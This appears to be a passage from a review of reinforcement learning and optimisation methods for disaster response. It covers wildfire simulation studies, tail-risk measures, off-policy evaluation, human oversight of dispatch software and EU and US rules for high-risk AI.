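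The last source of error is what the policy can observe. *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming* (Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer, 2024) simulates drones that survey a small fire while a helicopter drops water on it. The drones' reports update a map of where the fire probably is. The planner, which searches ahead instead of using a learned policy, treats this map as the real fire to keep the problem manageable. The researchers judged the resulting error acceptable in their simulations, but smoke could hide one side of a real fire for an hour. Wibowo and colleagues found that none of the studies they selected for comparison tested a change in what the policy observes.

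### Training on one place or two

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) provide the most direct test of these concerns in disaster response in *Brittle by Design*. They enlarged their earlier firefighting simulation to ten aircraft (five seaplanes and five electric vertical-takeoff aircraft). Every ten minutes, the policy assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas by attacking the fastest-moving part of the fire front. An episode ends when the fire is contained, when it leaves the 10-by-10-kilometre map, or after 24 hours.

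They trained one policy on a map of Palisades, one on a harder, hypothetical fire in the Pyrenees, and one on both. Each policy trained for 150,000 episodes, with fires starting at random points in a small region. They then tested each policy on 1,000 new fires per map, including a map of Salamis, a Greek island that none of the policies had trained on. They compared the policies with random tactics and with a fixed rule that sends the seaplanes to protect urban areas and the electric aircraft to protect water sources. The table gives average scores, where 1 means no damage and a negative score usually means the fire escaped.

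| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The policy trained on the Palisades map contained 98.1% of fires there but 6.2% in the Pyrenees, where the fixed rule contained 7.5% and a policy trained on the Pyrenees map contained 15.5%. On Salamis, the Palisades policy did worse than random tactics. But the Pyrenees policy lost little performance when tested on an easier map. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades was too easy for a policy to learn much there, since even random tactics contained 87.9% of its fires.

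Training on both places did not lower the score in either, but the order mattered. When the first half of training used Palisades and the second half used the Pyrenees, the average score over the two maps fell from 0.495 to 0.467, perhaps because the policy partly forgot Palisades.

A policy can also overfit to one fire on one map. A Pyrenees policy trained with a single ignition point scored 0.927 on fires starting there but −0.069 when the starting point varied, a failure that testing only on the training fire would have missed.

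Weather had a large effect on every policy. With temperatures 5 °C higher, humidity 10 percentage points lower and 20% more wind, the jointly trained policy's score on Palisades fell from 0.973 to 0.380. Its lead over the better comparator roughly doubled, from 0.113 to 0.232, because the comparators' scores fell even further. An agency that looked only at the lead would miss that the policy was now losing a large share of its fires.

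Even this harsher weather was mild compared with the real event. The simulated Palisades wind blows at 2.6 to 5.4 metres per second, a gentle breeze at most, and the harsher version reaches about 6.5. Jiang and colleagues describe the winds of January 2025 as hurricane-force, which means about 33 metres per second or more. Even if that refers only to gusts, the 98.1% containment rate is almost no evidence of what ten aircraft could have done that day, or of whether they could have flown.

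The results are good evidence that narrow training can produce a brittle policy, but weaker evidence that broad training produces a safe one. All three maps use the same fire model, so Salamis tests the policies in a new place but doesn't test how they handle errors in the simulator. Every policy also had perfect information and aircraft that followed every order. The study appears to have trained each policy only once, so its statistical tests account for differences between fires but not for random variation between training runs. The fixed rule was also weak. It did no better than random tactics on Palisades, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison may underestimate what a good rule could do.

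The scores also do not measure lives saved, because the reward, which the researchers call notional, adds burnt area, cost, emissions and deaths, each as a share of the worst possible total. On the Palisades map, the worst possible totals are 300,000 deaths and 131,224 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so one death counts as much as 0.44 tonnes. The penalty for a fire leaving the map is four times the penalty for the death of everyone on it. The policies therefore learned mainly to keep fires from leaving the map.

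### A forecaster and a helicopter

*Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (Mathur, Bellary Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) presents FireCastRL, a system that is meant to plan the response to a wildfire before it starts. A neural network uses weather records to estimate whether a fire will ignite at a given place and date. If the risk is high enough, the system builds a 3D simulation from the local terrain, vegetation and wind, and a helicopter policy trained with PPO fights a simulated fire there. Emergency managers receive a report with the predicted ignition point, the likely spread and a suggested sequence of water drops.

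The forecaster was right in 73.1% of test cases from January to April 2025, compared with 66.4% for the best of the simpler methods. The printed counts of correct and incorrect predictions give 73.1% only if their labels are swapped. The forecaster gave the Palisades fire a probability of 98.6%, but the paper does not report how many other places had a similar probability that day.

The forecaster looks more useful in the test than it would be in practice, because its input covers the 60 days before the date in question and the 15 days after it. On the day itself, a fire service would have to use a weather forecast for those last 15 days.

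The test also contained roughly as many fires as non-fires, but most places do not burn on most days. The forecaster caught 70% of fires and, with the labels corrected, raised a false alarm in about a quarter of the cases without a fire. If one in 1,000 of the places and dates it checks has a fire, it would raise about 340 false alarms for every correct one at these rates.

There is less evidence for the helicopter policy. In the pair of simulated runs that the paper displays, 1,529 cells burned with the learned policy and 4,931 with a rule-based one, which also used more than twice as much water. But the rule drops water without using any information about the fire. Beating it shows that the policy learned to respond to flames, but a rule that sends the helicopter to the nearest burning cell would be a more informative comparison. The study used real fires only to test the forecasts, so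 it did not measure whether the forecaster and the helicopter together would reduce the damage from an actual fire.

### The same problem in mathematical optimisation

Other methods of planning a disaster response also depend on a model, as reinforcement learning does. Boussioux and colleagues assign elite American firefighting crews to fires over two weeks, allowing for travel and rest. Their program uses integer optimisation, which searches for the best combination of whole-number decisions and calculates how far its plan could be from the best possible one. On realistic cases with up to 112 crews, the plans were within about 1.2% of the optimum, whereas reinforcement learning offers no guarantee of how close its plans are at this scale.

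However, the guarantee applies only to the model of fire growth, not to real fires. The researchers estimated this model from 8,336 daily records and used it both to make the plans and to score them. In the model, the plans saved an estimated 332,000 acres over the summers of 2023 and 2024 compared with sending no crews, while the best simple rule saved 170,000. Boussioux and colleagues say the absolute numbers depend on the model, but consider the relative improvement more informative.

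The relative improvement depends on the model too. Suppose a crew would save 100 acres at either of two fires, but the model estimates 150 at one and 50 at the other. The optimiser sends the crew to the first fire, for an estimated saving of 150 acres. A rule that ignores the estimates, such as going to the nearest fire, would have an estimated saving of 100 acres on average. The optimiser therefore seems 50% better, although either plan would save 100 acres. Nobody knows how much this happened in the study, because nobody can observe what the same fires would have done under the other plans.

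The model also omits the worst days, because the researchers dropped all records of growth above 4,000 acres a day, about 15% of the total, to concentrate on ordinary operations and remove reporting errors. They warn that the result does not describe extreme fires. A service could reasonably use such plans for a busy fortnight in July, but it would have no evidence for using them in a windstorm.

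### Ten deaths every time, or 900 once in a hundred

Even with a perfect simulator, designers must decide how much weight to give rare, extreme events. Suppose 10 people die in every event under policy A, while under policy B nobody dies in 99% of events and 900 people die in the other 1%. B has the lower average, 0.01 × 900 = 9 deaths per event, so training to minimise expected deaths will favour B.

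*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of events, where α is the confidence level. At α = 0.95, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of events.

| Measure of lives lost | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all events | 10 | 9 | B |
| CVaR, worst 5% of events | 10 | 180 | A |
| CVaR, worst 1% of events | 10 | 900 | A |

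Choosing B assumes that 900 deaths in one event are no worse than 10 deaths in each of 90 events. That is defensible, because each person who dies loses as much either way. It also assumes that the 1% estimate is accurate. B's average is 900 times the probability of the catastrophe, so B is better only if that probability is below 1.11%. At 1.2%, B averages 10.8 deaths and A is better. Historical records cannot distinguish between such close probabilities. If an agency has data on 40 past events, there is a 67% chance that they do not include the catastrophe, and B then appears to lose nobody.

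Choosing A means accepting one more death per event on average to avoid the catastrophe. People might accept this because 900 deaths at once would overwhelm the hospitals or destroy a community, or because they don't trust the 1% estimate. But CVaR leaves out everything outside the worst share of outcomes, which can lead to strange choices. If B lost only 11 people in its bad 1%, its average would be 0.11 deaths, yet A would still have the better CVaR over the worst 1%, with 10 deaths against 11. A designer can limit this problem by combining the average and CVaR, but must then choose another weight.

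CVaR is also hard to train on. Out of 1,000 simulated events, only ten fall in the worst 1%, so the estimate is noisy. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, address this with extreme value theory, fitting a curve to all losses above a lower threshold and extending it to the extreme ones. In simulated financial trading, policies trained this way lost less in extreme markets than policies trained on the few worst cases alone.

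That approach works if moderate losses help predict extreme ones. Policy B has no moderate losses, because its losses are either zero or 900. Similarly, a levee holds in every moderate flood and then fails in an extreme one. Engineers have to put this kind of failure into the simulator deliberately.

CVaR protects against unlucky outcomes within a simulator, but not against errors in the simulator itself. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *distributionally robust* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to do well even if the real environment differs from the simulated one. The designer still has to decide how large a difference to prepare for. A policy trained for a 20% increase in wind may fail in a hurricane, but one trained for every possible difference may be too cautious to help in an ordinary fire.

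### Testing a policy before anyone relies on it

The simplest test uses past events that played no part in training, as on the Lido. Developers should hold out entire events, because two days of the same fire are too similar for one to be a fair test of the other. Boussioux and colleagues went further by training on fires up to 2022 and testing on fires from 2023 and 2024, which is closer to how a service would use the model. But a replay can only show the hazard as it was, so if the policy sends a crew that nobody sent at the time, the result has to come from the simulator.

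A second test therefore varies the simulator. Fast simulators such as the one by Çakır and colleagues make it practical to run thousands of fires with different settings. Testers could make the fire spread 50% faster, close a bridge, delay every order by 20 minutes or have only 40% of residents leave. Making these changes one at a time shows which error does the most damage, and then combining them brings the test closer to a real disaster. Using another team's simulator also helps, because every version of one program may share the same mistake.

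All these tests should compare the learned policy with a strong alternative. For a fair comparison, a rule-based alternative should use the same information as the policy and be tuned on the same training events. In the Arctic evacuation and on the Lido, simple rules matched or beat the learned policy. Experienced responders could also work through the same simulated events, which would show whether the policy does better than the people it is supposed to help.

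### What past decisions can tell

A fire service with years of dispatch records might hope to test a new policy on them without any simulator. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would have done from records of decisions that others made. A common method gives each record a weight,

weight = (probability of the recorded action under the new policy) / (probability under the old practice)

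and averages the weighted outcomes. If dispatchers sent a second crew to a certain kind of fire a quarter of the time and the new policy would always send one, each record with a second crew gets a weight of 4 and the others get zero.

Disasters involve many decisions, and the weights for each decision multiply. Suppose a flood requires ten decisions between two options, and dispatchers chose each option half the time. A new policy with one fixed choice at each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten decisions in a given record. With records of 40 floods, there is about a 4% chance that even one matches. The estimate would usually be zero, and otherwise it would depend on a single flood with a weight of 1,024. Methods that also use a model of the outcomes need fewer exact matches, but the model's errors then affect the estimate again.

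People also often act for reasons that nobody writes down, and more records would not solve this problem. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that standard methods assume no *unmeasured confounding*, meaning that the decision-maker used no relevant information missing from the records. Incident commanders break this assumption when they act on unrecorded details, such as the colour of the smoke or the fear in a lookout's voice.

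In an invented example, 100 fires looked identical in the records, but commanders could see that 50 were dangerous and 50 were calm. They sent an extra crew to 40 of the dangerous fires and 10 of the calm ones. The extra crew cut losses from ten houses to eight in each dangerous fire and from two houses to one in each calm fire.

| | Dangerous fires | Calm fires | Average houses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
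| With extra crew | 40 fires, 8 houses each | 10 fires, 1 house each | 6.6 |
| Without extra crew | 10 fires, 10 houses each | 40 fires, 2 houses each | 3.6 |

The crew helped in every fire, yet the records seem to show that it cost three houses. Off-policy evaluation would recommend never sending one.

Boussioux and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where a simple regression linked more crews to faster-growing fires. They corrected for it by predicting both growth and crew numbers from the recorded conditions, then relating the errors in one prediction to the errors in the other. This accounts only for conditions that were recorded, and they note that some bias may remain. The corrected model shows that crews slow fires, but the researchers had required that extra crews never increase predicted growth. The direction of the effect is therefore partly an assumption, and the data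 mainly informs its size.

Analysts can partly address this by calculating a range instead of a single estimate. The analyst states how strongly unrecorded reasons might have influenced the decisions, and the method returns the best and worst values consistent with that assumption. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use such bounds to look for policies that improve on existing practice even in the worst case. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wide range means that the analyst should not trust the evaluation without more data. With 40 floods and commanders who rely on experience, the range will often be too wide to choose between two policies. Services could improve future records with little effort by asking dispatchers to note the reason for each decision and the options they rejected.

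### Exercises with responders

Exercises can test parts of a response that simulator designers usually make assumptions about. In a staged flood, for example, staff at a command post receive the policy's recommendations while organisers withhold a sensor reading, cut a radio channel or report that a road has closed. Developers can measure how long an order takes to reach a crew and see what the policy recommends when half its inputs are an hour old. They can then add the measured delays and failures to the simulator and retrain the policy, since these measurements are probably more accurate than guesses.

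Exercises cannot show whether the fire model is right, because they involve no real fire. They also cover few cases. If a policy fails seriously in one event out of 20, a service that holds ten exercises has a 60% chance of never seeing the failure.

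## Putting a learned policy into an emergency service

A policy that does well in exercises still has to work in a real control room, with patchy data, overloaded staff and legal duties. Many emergency services already use AI, mostly to find and track hazards rather than to choose the response.

### What services use AI for

An AI system's success at detecting fires is weak evidence that it can allocate crews, because allocation decisions are harder to check. When a camera system reports smoke on a ridge, a person can look at the picture to see whether the report is right. But if a policy sends the only free crew to that ridge, nobody can observe what would have happened had the crew gone elsewhere.

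*How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) reports that American agencies use AI throughout wildfire detection and monitoring. AI-powered cameras, satellite systems and weather tools help western states spot fires and send crews sooner. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) describes how federal agencies also fly drones to map fires, find hotspots and ignite burns. Researchers are still testing AI forecasts of fire and smoke.

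Software for deciding which fire gets the crews is at an earlier stage. Falconer describes the crew-assignment program by Boussioux and colleagues as research. It uses optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, sees potential in such work but adds, "I don't think we know yet to what degree."

Other projects aim to give commanders a better overview. Fraunhofer's *An AI-Driven Platform to Better Protect the Public* (2026) describes a civil protection dashboard that the German research organisation is developing to combine data from many sources and recognise a developing emergency early. The wildfire platform in Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) is also meant to help generate the best response quickly, and its developers are asking firefighting experts for advice. A platform that proposes a response needs to be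 tested as a decision tool, whether or not the proposals come from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is central to Fraunhofer's Lokab project. Fraunhofer's *AI Models for Crisis Management* (2026) describes researchers using it to develop automated logistics strategies for when infrastructure is badly damaged. A policy for moving supplies needs up-to-date stock figures, so an organisation that keeps its inventory on paper would have to type the figures in first.

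### Exit signs that respond to a fire

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used reinforcement learning for a smaller problem, guiding people out of a burning building. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires One Safe Step*, released in June 2026, describes a model called Safe Step that could control electronic exit signs. It learns from a building's layout and simulated fires. In use, it would use live sensor readings to update its directions as the fire grew.

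The reward is based on the *fractional effective dose*, the total toxic gas a person breathes along a route as a fraction of a harmful dose. Suppose the nearest exit is 20 seconds away through light smoke that adds 0.002 to the dose each second, and a farther exit is 50 seconds away through air that adds 0.001. At these rates, the near route gives a slightly lower dose, 0.04 against 0.05. But if the fire grows and the last ten seconds of the near route add 0.02 each, its total rises to 0.22. A policy that accounts for this growth sends the person to the farther exit.

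Fang, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations*, compared Safe Step with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path. Safe Step reduced the toxic dose by about 62% in one test case and found a usable route in another where Dijkstra's algorithm failed. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of learning, because Dijkstra's algorithm used only current conditions. A route planner with the same fire forecast and dose measure would have been a stronger comparison.

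The current model handles one storey. NIST plans a version with several interacting occupants, which matters because sending everyone to the same safe exit could cause a crush. The researchers describe the work as early-stage and estimate that similar technologies could start to appear in five to ten years, subject to regulatory approval and reliability tests.

### From the gauge to the crew

Most disaster policies would advise a duty officer instead of controlling a sign. Suppose a coastal town uses one to decide when to lay sandbags, which takes crews an hour. The streets flood when the tide gauge reaches 120 centimetres. At 6 p.m. the gauge reads 90 centimetres and the water is rising by 15 centimetres an hour, so the streets would flood at 8 p.m. and the order has to go out by 7 p.m.

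The first failure could be in the data. If the gauge loses its connection at 6 p.m. and the system keeps displaying the last reading, the policy keeps receiving a steady level of 90 centimetres and recommends waiting. At 7 p.m. the real level is 105, and the town misses its deadline soon after. The system can prevent this by recording the age of each reading and withholding recommendations when a reading is too old. The officer then knows about the fault but has no advice during a storm, when connections are most likely to fail.

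A policy network may give "keep watching" a probability of 0.97, which means it would choose that action 97% of the time in that state. An officer who sees "97%" on a screen could easily mistake this for the chance that the action is right. It would be more useful to display the forecast behind the recommendation, the main alternative and the latest time at which sandbags would still work.

The officer then needs time to check each recommendation. If 30 arrive in an hour and each takes four minutes to review, one officer has two hours of work every hour, so at least half the recommendations will go through unread or arrive late. Even with enough time, people may trust the machine too much. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes *automation bias*, in which people trust automated decisions more because they seem objective, and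 become less careful.

Distrusting a policy's recommendations can also do harm. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and an officer corrects four of the ten mistakes but overrules nine of the good recommendations. That leaves 85 right decisions, fewer than if the officer had accepted them all. The review may still be worthwhile if the four corrected mistakes would have killed people and the nine unnecessary changes only wasted time, so judging it requires knowing the consequences of the decisions as well as how many were right.

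Officers are most likely to improve on a policy when they have information it lacks. In Falconer, Fallon says of the model that "it only knows what we can provide to it", and gives the example of a road where the residents have no cars and need help to evacuate.

The last step is the order. The officer may reject the program's recommendation, or a crew may find the road blocked. Unless somebody records that the sandbags were not placed, the program may assume that they were and stop recommending them. The next decision would then rely on protection that the street does not have.

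If the street floods, the gauge operator, the developer, the officer and the head of the service could each blame another. Dcruz and colleagues note that the law usually treats machine learning as a tool and holds people responsible for the decision. They argue that it is unreasonable to hold users or manufacturers fully accountable for behaviour that neither could foresee or control. This argument is persuasive for an officer with two minutes to approve a stream of orders, but less so for the managers who put an unpredictable system in the control room, because they could have chosen not to. A service can reduce the confusion by deciding in advance who maintains the data, who sets the policy's limits, who may overrule it and who can switch it off. Each of those people also needs the time and authority to do the job.

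### Limits around the policy

*Action masking* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. A policy network gives each action i a score zᵢ and usually converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of action i = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Masking sets a forbidden action's score to minus infinity, so its probability becomes zero and the other actions' probabilities grow in proportion. If a policy gives evacuation 0.5, sandbags 0.3 and watching 0.2, masking evacuation changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The policy can never select a masked action, but the mask may be based on wrong information. A mask that forbids closed bridges will not stop a bus from crossing a damaged one that the map still shows as open. Masking also does not help the policy choose well among the remaining actions. If the town should evacuate, sandbags and watching may both be bad choices.

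A *safety filter* instead checks the consequences of the action the policy proposes. Suppose a helicopter has fuel for 60 minutes and must land with 10 in reserve. The filter allows any trip of up to 50 minutes, so it approves a village 24 minutes away. If a headwind stretches the return flight to 32 minutes, the helicopter lands with only four minutes of fuel. Planning for journeys 30% longer than forecast would prevent this, but it would rule out every village more than about 19 minutes away, and the people there would not get the helicopter's help. Similarly, the search robots in the *PA-SaR* study completed fewer searches with a safety check.

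A mandatory trigger, such as Venice's full evacuation at 150 centimetres, works outside the learned policy, which can't cancel or postpone it. But the trigger still depends on a forecast and does nothing at 149 centimetres. Training can also make the policy depend on the trigger. If the simulator always carries out the mandatory evacuation on time, the policy gets no practice at handling a real evacuation that starts late. Developers should include some failed triggers in training and testing.

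When the data or the policy fails, the service can go back to its written plan, but that plan may assume that crews are at their usual stations. If the policy has already moved half of them to the coast, the plan's inland response times will be wrong. A test of the fallback should therefore start with crews where the policy leaves them, and use staff who have practised working without the policy.

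The service can also run a simple rule beside the policy and ask the officer to review any disagreement, as Sano and colleagues propose for Venice. Suppose the policy and the rule are each wrong in 10% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 18% of decisions and are both wrong in only 1%. But if both use the same faulty gauge, they can agree on a wrong decision, and the officer gets no warning. Disagreement also doesn't show which of them is right, so the officer needs a separate source of information, such as a second gauge or a phone call to someone at the harbour.

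### What happens when people get advice

Dcruz and colleagues compared people with a learned agent, but the participants never worked with it, so the study has limited relevance here. Participants made five judgements in sequence. They decided whether a social media post about a disaster was informative, what kind of need it showed and how severe the damage was, and then assessed damage in a satellite image and a drone image. The 61 participants were 12 people involved in managing rescue or relief, 30 volunteers and 19 disaster victims.

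The learned agent received confidence scores from classifiers trained on such posts and images. It gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, which also ended the sequence, and lost 1 for asking for more data. The agent was right 88% of the time, compared with 82% for a rule that always took the classifier's top answer. The three groups of people averaged between 61% and 66%, but they did not see the classifiers' scores.

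The labels also gave the agent an advantage over people. The researchers grouped minor damage with major damage in the satellite images, but with no damage in the drone images, so a house with a few missing tiles could count as badly damaged in the first set and undamaged in the second. A program learns such a convention from thousands of examples, but a person judging by common sense gets one of the two wrong.

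An emergency manager might also misunderstand the request for more data, which replaced the post with a new one and so was closer to skipping a difficult case than investigating it. People used it in roughly a tenth of decisions and lost a point each time, and the trained agent did not use it in the final comparison.

With an accuracy of 88% per judgement, the agent gets all five judgements in a sequence right only 53% of the time (0.88⁵), if errors are independent. The paper also reports perfect scores in 1,736 of 1,809 test sequences, or 96%, but this doesn't fit its average score of 1.4 out of 5.

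The overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes matter most. The classifier for types of need found only 51% of the posts about affected people, and fewer than half of the posts it put in that category belonged there. The agent loses the same 5 points for missing a trapped family as for confusing two kinds of damage. The study shows that an agent can learn to make good use of imperfect classifiers, but not that it can dispatch crews or improve a human team's decisions.

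A randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre comes closer to answering the second question, although it tested a detector instead of a learned dispatch policy. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) had a program listen to calls and flag possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for a randomly chosen half of the 5,242 flagged calls. They recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

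Across all calls, the program alone recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts, but its alerts did not clearly help dispatchers recognise more. One possible reason is that only about one in eight flagged calls involved a confirmed cardiac arrest, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt an alert. A trial of a learned dispatch policy would likewise have to compare officers alone, the policy alone and officers with the policy. It should also include some deliberately wrong recommendations in simulated cases, to measure how many the officers catch.

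### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls, dispatches police, fire or medical services, sets their priorities or triages emergency patients. A policy that recommends which ambulance to send is high-risk even if an officer approves each order. It is less clear whether a policy that only decides when to place sandbags or change exit signs is high-risk, because neither task necessarily involves dispatching a first responder.

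Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, log its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. An emergency service using such a system must assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

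The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category. A service should confirm the date in the current consolidated text before relying on the delay. It would need the training, logs and override procedures to use the policy safely, so it has little reason to postpone them even if the legal deadline moves.

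In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Under these rules, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and AI used in safety-critical functions of emergency services is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for high-impact AI, including tests before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless they grant a waiver.

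The memorandum does not bind a city fire department that buys its own software. FireRescue1's *AI risk management* (2026) recommends that departments use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to evaluate, deploy and govern such tools. That framework is voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it.

### When waiting for approval costs lives

Human oversight under the EU Act does not require somebody to approve every dispatch in advance. Requiring this would be dangerous in some emergencies. On the Ontario survival curve for cardiac arrest, a patient has a 9.5% chance of surviving if the ambulance arrives in six minutes, compared with 5.9% if it arrives in eight. A two-minute wait for approval would therefore mean between three and four more deaths for every 100 patients whom the ambulance would otherwise have reached in six minutes.

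Approval could still save more people by preventing mistakes. Suppose that no patient survives a wrong automatic dispatch and that the officer catches every error. The two-minute check would then save lives overall only if the automatic system got more than 38% of dispatches wrong, and a 30-second check only if it got more than about 11% wrong. A service with a reasonably accurate system would do better to send the ambulance at once and have a dispatcher check the decision while the ambulance is on its way. The same argument applies to exit signs, because nobody has time to approve each arrow during a fire.

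The case for a human decision is strongest when an action is hard to reverse and there is time to think. A nursing home cannot undo an evacuation once its residents are on a coach, and the move itself may kill some of them, as it did near Fukushima. If the flood is twelve hours away, a half-hour delay to call the home and the place that will receive its residents does little harm. The caller may also learn that the beds are not ready, which is information the policy could not have had.

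Another reason for caution is that a faulty policy can repeat the same mistake in every similar call until somebody notices, whereas a tired dispatcher may send one ambulance to the wrong address. Policy mistakes are more likely in rare disasters. The US Government Accountability Office, which Falconer cites, warns that limited data on rare events can hinder AI forecasts of extreme wildfires, and the same shortage affects a policy trained on such forecasts. Fallon says that fire officials remain in control of strategy and that people still need to make decisions about risk.

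A service can give software different amounts of authority over different decisions. It could let the software send the nearest ambulance immediately, require a dispatcher's approval before the software moves the last crew out of a district, and leave hospital evacuations to a commander. The service would have to set these boundaries before the emergency, because an officer with 30 unread recommendations has no time to work out which ones need a decision.
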